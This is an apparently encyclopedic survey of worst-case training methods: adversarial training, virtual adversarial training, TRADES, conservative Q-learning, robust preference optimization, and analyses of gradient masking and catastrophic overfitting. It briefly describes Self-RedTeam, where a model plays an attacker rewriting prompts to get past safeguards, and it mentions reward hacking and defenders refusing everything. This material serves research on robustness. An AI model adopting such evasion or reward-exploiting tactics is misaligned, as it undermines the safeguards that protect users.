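# Worst-case training defined by the model's own beliefs: adversarial training, conservative Q-learning, robust preference optimization and red-teaming

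## Worst-case training and where a model's beliefs enter it

Worst-case training is a family of machine-learning methods that prepare a model for the hardest case in some set of possibilities, whereas ordinary training prepares it for the average case in its data. Researchers use it to keep small changes to a picture from fooling image classifiers, to learn control policies from old records without trying risky actions, to fit language models to noisy human judgements, and to harden chatbots against hostile prompts.

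To find the hardest case, a method usually has to use the model's current estimates, such as its predictions, the value it assigns to an action, or which of two answers it prefers. "Belief" here means only an estimate of this kind. Some methods also use these estimates to determine what counts as possible, or even what counts as correct. Such training might make a model cautious specifically where it is likely to be wrong, but it might also reinforce the model's own errors.

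### The minimax objective

The idea is older than machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order papers before knowing how many will sell. Suppose a paper costs 1 dollar and sells for 3, unsold copies are worthless, and daily demand lies between 40 and 100. Each unsold copy loses 1 dollar, and each missed sale forgoes 2 dollars of profit. If the vendor orders 100 papers and demand is 40, the loss is 60 dollars, while ordering 40 when demand is 100 forgoes 120 dollars. Ordering 80 minimizes the worst-case loss, which is 40 dollars at either extreme of demand.

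In a learning problem the model's parameters, written θ, take the place of the order:

```
minimize over θ:   the maximum over P in U of   E_P[ loss(θ, Z) ]
```

Z is a data point, and the *loss* measures how badly the model does on it. U is the *uncertainty set*, also called the ambiguity set, which contains the possibilities that the method guards against. The inner maximum finds the *worst case*, the member of U with the highest expected loss for the current θ. The outer minimum then adjusts θ to lower that loss. Work on decision-making often maximizes value instead of minimizing loss. The same idea is then called *pessimism*, and it means choosing the policy with the highest value under the worst member of the set.

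The members of U can be single outcomes, like the vendor's demand figures, or whole probability distributions. Kuhn and colleagues explain that researchers turned to distributions because the single-outcome version treats everything in the set alike and can be too conservative for practical use. Suppose the vendor's records show that days are either quiet (40 sales) or busy (100), and that between 40 and 60 percent of days are busy. The best order rises to 100, and the worst expected loss falls from 40 dollars to 36. Enlarging the set makes the answer more cautious, while a set with only one distribution gives ordinary training.

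### The vocabulary of predictions and preferences

A *probability estimate* is the number between 0 and 1 that a model assigns to an outcome, such as 0.9 for "cat". Estimates are *calibrated* if outcomes given an estimate of 0.9 occur about nine times in ten.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first's probability divided by the second's. It is zero when the two are identical, and it depends on direction, so the divergence from a fair coin to a coin with 90 percent heads is 0.51, while the reverse is 0.37. Many uncertainty sets consist of every distribution within some KL divergence of a central one, so the distributions they include depend heavily on how that centre is chosen.

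A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. Developers tune the policy with *preference pairs*, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label recording which one a person or another model preferred. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline, then builds two robust versions of it, WDPO and KLDPO. In the usual pipeline, a *reward model* gives each response a score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the probability that one response beats the other. A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of one gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance. Training then raises the policy's expected score, minus a penalty for KL divergence from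 a reference policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It rests on the fact that the best policy for a given reward also reveals that reward, up to a constant for each prompt:

```
reward(response) = β · log( policy(response) / reference(response) ) + constant
```

Here β is the weight on the KL penalty. A policy is therefore an implicit reward model, and DPO fits it directly to the labels. This means a DPO-trained model also has a measurable preference between any two responses, which an adversary can oppose.

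Methods in this area use pessimism because reward and preference models become unreliable outside their training data. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the models' scores, to this unreliability.

### Fixed sets, moving sets and model-generated cases

A *fixed set* has a centre and size that come from data or a designer's choice and do not change during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained image classifiers this way. The set around each training image contains every image whose pixels differ from it by at most a small amount ε. A gradient search looks for the image in that set on which the current network has the highest loss, and the network then trains on that image with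 the original image's true label. After an update the search may find a different image, but the set and the label stay the same.

This is a *model-dependent worst case*, and every minimax method has one, because that is what the inner maximum computes. For the newsvendor, the worst demand is 100 after an order of 60 and 40 after an order of 95. The worst case can also be taken over labels instead of images. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) starts from an outside score for each preference pair, say a 0.8 probability that the first response is better, and allows the true probability to lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0 (the paper's radius parameter would be 0.25 here). This range is the same whichever response the current model favours, but the worst case is 0.6 if the model leans towards the first response and 1.0 if it leans towards the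 second.

None of this changes the objective. Anyone could write down the worst-case loss as a function of θ before training and use it afterwards to compare two models.

In a *model-dependent set*, by contrast, the centre, size or units come from the model's current estimates. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) extends adversarial training to unlabelled images by using the network's current prediction in place of the true label. Suppose the network gives an unlabelled photograph of a dog a 0.9 probability of being a cat. The method searches for a nearby image on which the prediction differs most from 0.9, then trains the network to predict 0.9 there too. If the estimate later rises to 0.95, so does the target. Miyato and colleagues justify this by arguing that predictions should be close to the truth when labelled examples are plentiful, an assumption that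 can be tested with held-out labels.

In operations research, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (Luo and Mehrotra, 2018) gives a general form for sets that move, writing the set as a function of the decision. In one example, a newsvendor's demand depends on the selling price, so raising the price shifts the plausible range of demand, and the minimization takes that shift into account. Virtual adversarial training ignores the corresponding shift, because at each step it treats the current prediction as a constant (*stop-gradient*). With a fixed set, treating the worst case as a constant still gives the correct gradient, by Danskin's theorem, which Kim and colleagues invoke. But holding the centre constant when the set moves changes the problem, and training may settle at a *stable point*, a model that is optimal for the target it induces but not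 necessarily the best overall.

*Model-generated cases* are hard inputs written by the model or by an opponent trained against it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt to get past safeguards, and the defender answers it. A separate model scores the exchange, and one side's gain is the other's loss. If the attacker always found the worst possible prompt, this would again be a fixed set with a model-dependent worst case. A real attacker finds only the prompts that its training against this particular defender has equipped it to find, so the defender's current answers affect which prompts it faces later.

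The target moves only when the set depends on the model or the model generates the cases. A falling loss may then mean that the model has improved or that the target has drifted towards it. It also matters why the target moves. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that plans for the worst of its most probable world-models, taking enough of them to cover, say, 95 percent of its belief. That set changes because the agent uses Bayes' rule to reweight the models after new observations, whereas the target for the dog photograph can change when nobody has learned anything new about the photograph.

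### Testing for calibrated humility

*Calibrated humility* is caution that is larger where the model's error is larger and that shrinks as evidence arrives. A method has it only if its uncertainty set contains the truth as often as its designers state. Kuhn and colleagues give the basic theorem that if the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − η, then with at least that probability the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss for every decision at once. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, 2026) obtains a certified lower bound on performance under a similar condition. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) does too. It trains the policy against the worst of several candidate reward models, and its argument requires at least one of them to approximate the true reward well. None of these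 guarantees applies if the truth lies outside the set.

Coverage can be calibrated with data rather than assumed. In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fit a pilot policy, freeze it, and use a separate batch of labelled comparisons to size their sets for a chosen miss rate. They also bound the miss rate when the assumed preference model is wrong. With a target miss rate of 10 percent, a 5 percent allowance for the observed labels and an average misfit of 1 percent, the bound is 12 percent. This bound applies to the average over prompts, so the sets could miss far more often on an unusual kind of prompt.

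A method must also be more cautious on inputs where the model is more often wrong. Comparing the width of the set, or the size of the penalty, with the model's errors on held-out labels tests this. The method of Kim and colleagues does this only in part. Its penalty on confident predictions is largest when the outside score is near 0.5. But a pair with a single yes-or-no vote has a score of exactly 0 or 1, so the method becomes ordinary DPO on these pairs, which have the least evidence, unless the user smooths the labels first.

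Kuhn and colleagues report that the critical rate for shrinking a set's radius is one over the square root of the number of observations. If the radius shrinks faster, the effect of the caution is lost in sampling noise, and if it shrinks more slowly, the caution outweighs the noise. But to guarantee that it covers the whole distribution, a common kind of set may have to shrink much more slowly than the critical rate. In ten dimensions, halving the radius of such a set takes about a thousand times as much data.

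Shrinkage also doesn't happen by itself. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) push down the estimated values of actions that may look better than the data warrant. They show that the penalty needed for a guaranteed lower bound falls as data accumulate, but someone still has to reduce the penalty. In LatentCP-DPO, a bias from the sets can persist however many optimization prompts the developers add, as long as the labelled calibration sample stays the same size. The extra prompts carry no labels, so they provide no evidence about preferences and don't justify less caution. The shrinkage test doesn't apply when the set describes what an attacker can do, as ε does for images, because more data give no reason to make that set smaller.

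### Testing for self-caused instability

*Self-caused instability* means cycling, collapse, runaway caution or self-confirmation that arises because the training target depends on the model. These problems can also have other causes, so the cause needs checking. For example, suppose a vendor chooses each morning's order to suit whichever kind of day would have been worst for yesterday's order. An order of 100 makes the quiet day the worst, so the next order is 40, which makes the busy day the worst, so the vendor orders 100 again. The orders alternate forever even though the set of possible days never changes. Ahmed's convergence proof, like many for minimax problems, covers only the average over training steps, so the individual steps can still cycle.

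A controlled comparison gives better evidence of the cause than the symptom does. It uses two training runs, one in which the set or the opponent changes with the model and one in which it is frozen at an earlier state. If the problem disappears in the frozen run, the dependence on the model probably caused it.

Training against a changing opponent can, however, reduce collapse, in which the cases or answers narrow to a few types. When Liu and colleagues trained the Self-RedTeam attacker against a frozen defender, its attacks clustered around a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. Self-play, in which the defender also trains, produced attacks that were 17.8 percent more diverse by the team's measure.

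A sign of runaway caution is that a model's value estimates, or the share of prompts it answers, keep falling with no new evidence of danger. A defender that sees only harmful prompts can win by refusing everything, so Self-RedTeam's attacker also writes harmless requests that look harmful, and the defender loses points for refusing them. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

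Self-confirmation is the hardest of these to see because, once "cat" has become the target for the dog photograph, that part of the loss no longer reflects the error. Only a label from outside can expose it. An agent that avoids an action has a related problem, since it never collects the observations that might show the action is safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent can hand control to a mentor for this reason.

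### Where the main methods stand

Some methods are hard to classify. Conservative Q-learning works with Q-values, estimates of the long-run reward from taking an action in a given state, and its adversary favours actions whose current Q-values are high. The adversary starts from a fixed uniform distribution over actions in one variant, and from the previous policy, which changes during training, in another. Both variants also train the Q-values on targets computed partly from earlier Q-values. LatentCP-DPO uses a frozen model to define the set its adversary chooses from, so the set counts as fixed. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) lets the adversary choose any reward model in a broad class, and uses a penalty for poor fit to the preference data, rather than a sharp cutoff, to keep the choice near what the data support.

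| Method | What is uncertain | Centre of the set | Who or what picks the worst case | Does the target move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | The input | Each training image, with its true label | Gradient search on the current model | No |
| Virtual adversarial training, Miyato and colleagues | The input and its label | The image, with the model's current prediction as its label | Gradient search on the current model | Yes |
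| Conservative Q-learning, Kumar and colleagues | The value of actions that the data barely cover | A uniform distribution over actions, or the previous policy | A formula that favours high current Q-values | Partly |
| Pessimistic Bayesian agent, Cohen and Hutter | The world-model | The agent's most probable world-models | The agent's planner, which takes the minimum over those models | Yes, as observations arrive |
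| Adversarial reward model, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* | The reward | Reward models that fit the preference data | A reward model chosen against the current policy | No |
| P3O, Gupta and colleagues | The preference model | Fixed preference data | A pessimistic training objective | No |
| WDPO and KLDPO, Xu and colleagues | The joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels | The training data | An adversary that raises the current DPO loss | No |
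| DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues | The preference label | An outside preference score | A formula that opposes the model's current lean | No |
| LatentCP-DPO, Liu and colleagues | Relative rewards | A frozen pilot policy and held-out labels | The minimum over the set for each candidate policy | No |
| Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues | The prompt | Seed prompts that the model rewrites | The same model in the attacker's role | Yes, with every update |

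## Adversarial training against the model's own predictions, 2013 to 2019

A change too small to see doesn't alter what a photograph shows, so it shouldn't alter the label a classifier gives it. But in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a neural network misread an image, and found one for every image they tried. Researchers call these deliberately altered images *adversarial examples*. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet a network still got 51 percent of them right.

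Szegedy and colleagues also trained on adversarial examples, mixing a pool of them into the ordinary training data and steadily replacing part of the pool with new ones. A small MNIST network trained this way had an error rate below 1.2 percent, compared with about 1.3 percent with dropout, a common way of preventing overfitting. But each example required its own slow search, and the method helped only when the team altered the outputs of the network's inner layers as well as the images.

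### True labels and a fixed ball

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step:

```
x' = x + ε · sign( gradient of the loss with respect to x )
```

Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. This works because small shifts add up. If a network responds roughly linearly to its 784 input pixels, moving each by 0.1 in its worst direction changes the output by 78.4 times the average size of a weight. The team then trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, recomputing the adversarial ones as the network changed.

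Without adversarial training, a network misclassified 89.4 percent of adversarial examples, while a larger network of the same kind misclassified 17.9 percent after the training. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 percent. The benefit therefore came from using the model to choose the change that would increase its error most.

For logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights w and an offset b, the one-step search finds the exact worst case. With labels y of +1 or −1, the worst-case loss is

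```
log( 1 + exp( ε·‖w‖₁ − y·(w·x + b) ) )
```

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The quantity y·(w·x + b) is the margin by which the classifier gets the image right, and the adversary subtracts ε·‖w‖₁ from it. That deduction is the same for every image, however ambiguous the image is. It matters little where the margin is already large and a lot where the margin is small, but nothing in it estimates how likely the classifier is to be wrong.

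Adversarial training also assumes that a perturbed image keeps its original label. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the procedure to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points. The copied label is wrong if an allowed perturbation moves the image across a real boundary between classes. But a mistaken network can't change that label, because it comes from the dataset.

A single step may miss the worst point in the ball, and training on single-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues took many small steps instead, returning to the ball whenever a step left it. To test whether this search comes close to the true worst case, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that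 attacks that follow gradients won't find a much worse point, but it can't rule out an isolated one that they never reach. Against the strongest attacks they tested, their best networks kept more than 89 percent accuracy on MNIST and 46 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### Virtual labels

All of this needs a label for every training image. Virtual adversarial training, the method of Miyato and colleagues, uses the network's current prediction instead. Each training step has three parts:

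1. Record the network's predicted label distribution for an image x, using its current parameters, written θ̂.
2. Find the perturbation r, no longer than ε, that changes this prediction the most.
3. Adjust the parameters θ so that the prediction at x + r moves towards the recorded one.

In symbols:

```
r*         = the r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε that maximizes  KL( p(·|x, θ̂) ‖ p(·|x + r, θ̂) )

LDS(x, θ)  = KL( p(·|x, θ̂) ‖ p(·|x + r*, θ) )

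total loss = loss on the labelled images
             + α · average of LDS over labelled and unlabelled images
```

LDS stands for "local distributional smoothness", and training reduces it. The team kept the weight α at 1 in all the main experiments, so they had only ε to tune.

The second part needs a different search from the one-step method above. With no perturbation, the two predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The search therefore has to use the curvature to find a direction. For small r, the divergence is about ½·rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so the worst direction is the dominant eigenvector of H, along which the divergence curves most steeply.

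For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, H has more than nine million entries, and computing it for every image would be too slow. *Power iteration* approximates the steepest direction without computing H in full. It multiplies a random direction d by H, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the part of d that lies along the steepest direction more than the rest, so d gradually turns towards that direction. The product Hd is quick to compute because it is approximately the gradient of the divergence at a tiny step along d, divided by the length of the step. One round was enough in practice, as the error rates on CIFAR-10 with one, two and four rounds were 14.18, 14.19 and 14.25 percent.

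Because the frozen copy θ̂ holds the prediction at x constant, only changes to the prediction at x + r* can lower the loss. Without freezing, the network could also make the two predictions agree by changing the one at x. After each update, the new parameters become θ̂, so the target changes too. The training also ignores how r* would shift with θ, because Miyato and colleagues found that derivative slow to compute and noisy. Freezing isn't always the better choice. Terjék's *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) adapted the method to the critic in an image-generating system, a network that scores real and generated pictures, and got better results without holding the output at the original input fixed.

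### Few labels and low error rates

Miyato and colleagues' argument for choosing perturbations with the model's own predictions instead of the true labels depends on plentiful labels. With all 60,000 MNIST labels, this substitution did not increase error. Virtual adversarial training reached an error rate of 0.64 percent, compared with 0.71 percent for the best version that used the true labels for this step and 1.11 percent for ordinary training.

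But the method became known for its results with few labels, where that argument is weakest. With 100 labelled digits, its error rate on MNIST was 1.36 percent, against 6.81 percent for smoothing in random directions. With 4,000 labelled images, a small network's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 14.87 percent, against 18.56 percent for random smoothing. The team reached its best CIFAR-10 result, 10.55 percent, by using a larger network, shifted and mirrored copies of the images, and an extra term that rewards confident predictions on unlabelled images. The best earlier method it listed had an error rate of 11.29 percent.

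The assumption that images close together usually share a label explains this success better. Miyato and colleagues illustrate it with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the classifier's boundary ran through the middle of clusters, so neighbouring points received different labels. The smoothing pressure was highest there and pushed the boundary into the gaps between clusters. The few labelled points then determined each cluster's label. The early predictions were often wrong, but the method still worked because the labels in each cluster outweighed them.

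Error rates don't show whether the network became any less confident in its remaining mistakes. The term that rewards confident predictions improved accuracy, but it also pushes the network to be confident about unlabelled images. The neighbourhoods were also large. On CIFAR-10, the best value of ε produced images that Miyato and colleagues describe as close to total corruption.

### Smoothing a wrong prediction

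The dog photograph from the previous section, which the network mistakes for a cat, shows what happens when training uses no label. To simplify the arithmetic, we can place images on a line, with the photograph at 0 and its allowed neighbours between −1 and 1. The classifier is a logistic regression that gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 at −1, 0.90 at 0 and 0.98 at 1.

The KL divergence from the photograph's prediction is 0.23 at −1 and 0.09 at 1, so the search picks −1, where the classifier is less sure of its mistake and so closer to the truth. Training pulls the estimate at −1 towards 0.90, and one gradient step of size 1 raises it from 0.60 to 0.73. The same step raises the photograph's own estimate from 0.90 to 0.92, because the classifier uses the same parameters for both images. Freezing the target only stops the loss from moving it directly, so the next step takes 0.92 as its target.

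If the true label is "dog", the worst neighbour is instead the one at 1, where the classifier is most sure of "cat". The same training step now lowers the photograph's estimate from 0.90 to 0.77.

In this example, smoothing reinforces the error because the neighbour whose prediction differs most lies towards the decision boundary. Correct labels nearby could still reverse the outcome, as they did in the two-dimensional demonstration. Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels give a sense of how many correct labels that takes. Lee, Kim and Seo (2022), in *Context-based Virtual Adversarial Training for Text Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained text classifiers with and without virtual adversarial training:

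| Task and share of labels corrupted | Plain network, accuracy | With virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes), 70%, spread evenly | 59.9% | 87.7% |
| Encyclopedia entries (14 classes), 90%, spread evenly | 34.0% | 93.5% |
| Encyclopedia entries (14 classes), 90%, spread unevenly | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| Film reviews (2 classes), 50%, spread evenly | 49.7% | 48.7% |

The surprising result in the second row is possible because the correct label is still the most common one. With 90 percent corruption spread evenly over 13 wrong classes, each wrong class gets about 7 percent of the labels and the correct class keeps 10 percent. Smoothing over neighbours can recover the correct label as long as it remains the most common. With two classes and half the labels flipped, neither label is more common, so smoothing has no majority to recover. Under uneven corruption, a wrong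 class can become the most common label, and smoothing would then spread it, although the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to confirm that this happened.

So the substitution can be safe even if the estimate is inaccurate, as long as the errors are scattered among neighbours that are mostly right. Errors shared by a whole cluster are dangerous, and a smoothness score can't detect them because a cluster that is uniformly wrong is perfectly smooth.

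### TRADES: a label beside the moving target

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, kept a true-label term in the loss for every labelled image. They start from an identity. A classifier's error under attack equals its ordinary error plus its *boundary error*, the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to flip them. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

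```
minimize over θ:  average of  [  L( f(x), y )
                                 + (1/λ) · max over x' within ε of x of  L( f(x), f(x') )  ]
```

Here f(x) is the network's output and L measures how much two outputs, or an output and a label, differ. The first term pulls the prediction towards the true label y. The second penalizes differences between the predictions for the image and its worst neighbour, regardless of the label. Its target therefore depends on the model, as in virtual adversarial training. But TRADES freezes neither output during the update, so the prediction at x can also move towards its neighbour's.

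The weight 1/λ sets how much agreement counts relative to correctness. In the dog photograph example, now with the label included and disagreement measured by KL divergence, one step with a weight of 1 lowers the "cat" estimate from 0.90 to 0.81. With a weight of 6, the estimate barely changes, and the estimates across the whole neighbourhood level out at about 0.89. The label still moves the estimate in the right direction, but at first the network mostly learns to give consistent estimates across the neighbourhood.

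Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case in which inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε, and the correct label alternates from one stripe to the next. A perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can flip all its answers by moving each input into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack can make it worse. As 1/λ grows, TRADES tends towards this constant classifier.

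The same trade-off is milder on real images. With a modest network on CIFAR-10, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under attack from 26.5 to 50.6 percent and lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.3 to 81.7 percent. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6 percent under attack and 84.9 percent on clean images. In the same conditions, the earlier method of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.0 percent under attack and 87.3 percent on clean images.

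The agreement term in TRADES needs no label, so the method also extends to unlabelled images, but there no label ties the model's predictions to the correct answer. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a variant in which a separate network, trained in the ordinary way and then frozen, provides both the label and the smoothing target for each unlabelled image. Because this network is frozen, the target can't drift towards the model being trained. The frozen network's mistakes don't grow, but the unlabelled part of the loss doesn't correct them either.

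### Confidence after adversarial training

If worst-case training makes a network less overconfident, its confidence should fall most where it is wrong. The first measurements were discouraging. Before adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues' network had an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its mistakes on adversarial examples. After adversarial training it made far fewer mistakes, but its average confidence in them was still 81.4 percent.

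Results looked more favourable in a much larger study, *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022), which compared 71 adversarially robust networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. The robust networks were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, even on clean images, but they were also less confident in their right answers. Expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence, was 0.19 for the robust CIFAR-10 networks and 0.67 for the ordinarily trained ones.

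The size of that gap is doubtful. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are right about 95 percent of the time, and a network with that accuracy can be overconfident by only 5 points on average, so overconfidence can't produce a standard calibration error of 0.67. The ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers, but extra data could also explain it, because some of the robust networks were trained on data that their ordinary counterparts weren't.

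Grabinski and colleagues also checked whether confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones, a closer test of humility. Robust and ordinary networks did about equally well on clean images. The robust networks did clearly better under gradient attacks similar to those used in their training, but they were not clearly better at detecting images altered by an unfamiliar attack. The team concludes that adversarially trained networks are less overconfident but not better calibrated in general.

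By contrast, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), the newest broad measurement, found slightly worse calibration with adversarial training. It evaluated 326 networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. In a matched comparison of 11 designs, a combined calibration error was 0.0068 with adversarial training and 0.0056 without it. The evidence for a real difference is weak (p < 0.2), and the scale isn't comparable with that of the 2022 study. Across all 326 networks, robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated. Training on a larger dataset clearly reduced calibration error, which strengthens the suspicion that extra data explains part of the 2022 result.

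Calibration error also doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, and a network that stops being overconfident can become underconfident instead. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, explain how too much smoothing can cause underconfidence in networks with a hard limit on how fast the output may change as the input changes. This limit is stricter than the smoothness that adversarial training imposes. Where the correct label changes sharply over a short distance, such a network can't change its output fast enough, so it spreads its probability over several classes even when the right answer is certain. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, search for images that expose underconfidence and train on them alongside ordinary adversarial examples.

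*CalCErt* (2026), which develops guarantees for medical image classifiers, points out that an attack can also make a network's confidence arbitrarily too high or too low while its answers stay correct. A certificate of robust accuracy therefore doesn't cover the probabilities a doctor might rely on.

After each pass through the training data, Chiron and colleagues check the network's confidence against labelled images outside the training set. They tighten the smoothness constraint if the network is overconfident and loosen it if the network is underconfident. Runs from four different starting values settled on the same one. The constraint changes with the model here too, but it is adjusted using outside labels, whereas virtual adversarial training has no such check on its unlabelled images.

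## Adversarial training that collapses because of the model itself, 2018 to 2026

When adversarial training uses true labels and a fixed limit on pixel changes, the network can't change either one. But it does affect the search for each worst case, because the search follows the network's gradient. The training loss can therefore fall because the network has become harder to fool, or because its gradient no longer leads the search to the images that fool it.

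### Gradient masking

*Gradient masking* means that a network's gradients no longer lead to the inputs that fool it, although such inputs still exist. For example, if the allowed changes to a photograph form a line from −1 to 1, with the original at 0, the network's loss might be 0.1 at the original, 0.2 at −1 and 3.0 at 0.6, and rise very slightly to the left of 0. A single-step attack follows that slope, jumps to −1 and finds a loss of 0.2, while a search of the whole line would find 3.0. Training on the image at −1 doesn't fix the weakness at 0.6, and a test that uses the same attack won't reveal it.

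*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr et al., 2018) showed that single-step adversarial training has a degenerate solution of this kind. The loss develops small bends near each training image that make straight-line extrapolation useless for finding strong attacks, so the network learns to produce weak attacks instead of resisting strong ones. Perturbations computed on a different network still fooled it, which showed that the bends were only hiding its weakness. The paper's remedy was to add perturbations computed on other, already trained networks, which the network in training can't influence.

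Treating the perturbation as a constant during each update doesn't prevent gradient masking. It removes any direct reward for weakening the attack, but every update still changes the gradient the next attack will follow. Danskin's theorem, which justifies this treatment, also assumes the search has found the true worst case.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on single-step attacks often becomes more robust for several epochs (passes through the data), then loses all resistance to multi-step attacks within a few updates. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this *catastrophic overfitting* in 2020, according to *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022).

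He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, measured it on CIFAR-10. They let the attack change each pixel by up to 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale:

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Under a single-step attack | Under a multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without collapse | 75.2% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| With collapse | 75.9% | 99.3% | 0.1% |

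The collapsed network did better on attacked images than on clean ones, so the attack was helping it. Anyone who tracked only accuracy against single-step attacks would have seen a steady improvement. The collapse came at epoch 23 with a limit of 8/255 and at epoch 10 with 16/255. A larger network collapsed sooner, at epochs 15 and 4 respectively. These timings aren't typical, because the team turned off random starting points and weight decay (a pull towards small weights) to make the collapse easy to reproduce.

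Two early explanations failed when researchers tested them. Wong and colleagues suspected that single-step attacks reach only the corners of the allowed region, so the network overfits to them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then restricted a multi-step attack to the corners, and training didn't collapse. They proposed that random starting points help by making perturbations smaller on average, but other researchers later prevented collapse with larger perturbations. In all these studies, the loss after the collapse curves so sharply around each image that a single straight step no longer finds a damaging perturbation.

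### What the network learns instead

He et al. tested whether the perturbation itself had begun to encode the label. They gave every image a random label, computed the single-step perturbation that should make the network less likely to predict that label, and counted how often the network predicted it anyway. With ten classes, a normally trained network should do so less than 10 percent of the time. After the collapse, the rate rose to about 40 percent in a network trained with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and to more than 90 percent in one trained with 16/255. In the 16/255 network, a perturbation meant to make "ship" less likely usually led the network to predict "ship", whatever the image showed.

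The team calls this *self-fitting*. The attack computes its perturbation from the network's weights and the label, so the perturbation contains a trace of both, which the network learns to recognize. For one image, the team also increased the perturbation gradually from zero. Small perturbations lowered the probability of the chosen label, as an attack should, but those near full size raised it, because the network had fitted itself to the step length used in training.

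Much of this ability depended on a single channel in the first layer, the one whose output varied most. When the team deleted it, single-step accuracy fell from 99.3 to 13.0 percent, while accuracy on clean images changed by only 0.4 points. In the network that hadn't collapsed, the same deletion lowered single-step accuracy by only 2.6 points. When training continued without the channel, the collapsed network regained some multi-step robustness for a few epochs.

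Self-fitting describes what a collapsed network does, but it doesn't explain why networks learn to resist attacks at first and then stop resisting them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the reason in the data by adding a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, one pattern per class, and varying its strength. An attacker can cancel a pattern much weaker than the allowed perturbation but not one much stronger.

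Single-step training on the original images didn't collapse at perturbation limits of 4/255 and 6/255. Adding very weak patterns to the images changed little, and adding very strong ones gave high robustness because the pattern alone was enough to classify the image. Patterns about as strong as the perturbation limit reduced robust accuracy to zero.

The team tested what the networks relied on by showing them images with no pattern and images with the wrong class's pattern. Networks trained ordinarily used only the patterns, while those given multi-step training used both the patterns and the original image content. Single-step training also produced networks that used both until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and they used only the patterns. The team argues that combining the two sources makes the network's loss surface curve more sharply. Multi-step attacks detect and penalize this curvature,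 but single-step attacks don't. Once the curvature makes the single-step attack ineffective, training no longer pushes the network to use the harder features. At the end of training, curvature was 100 times as high with single-step training as with multi-step training.

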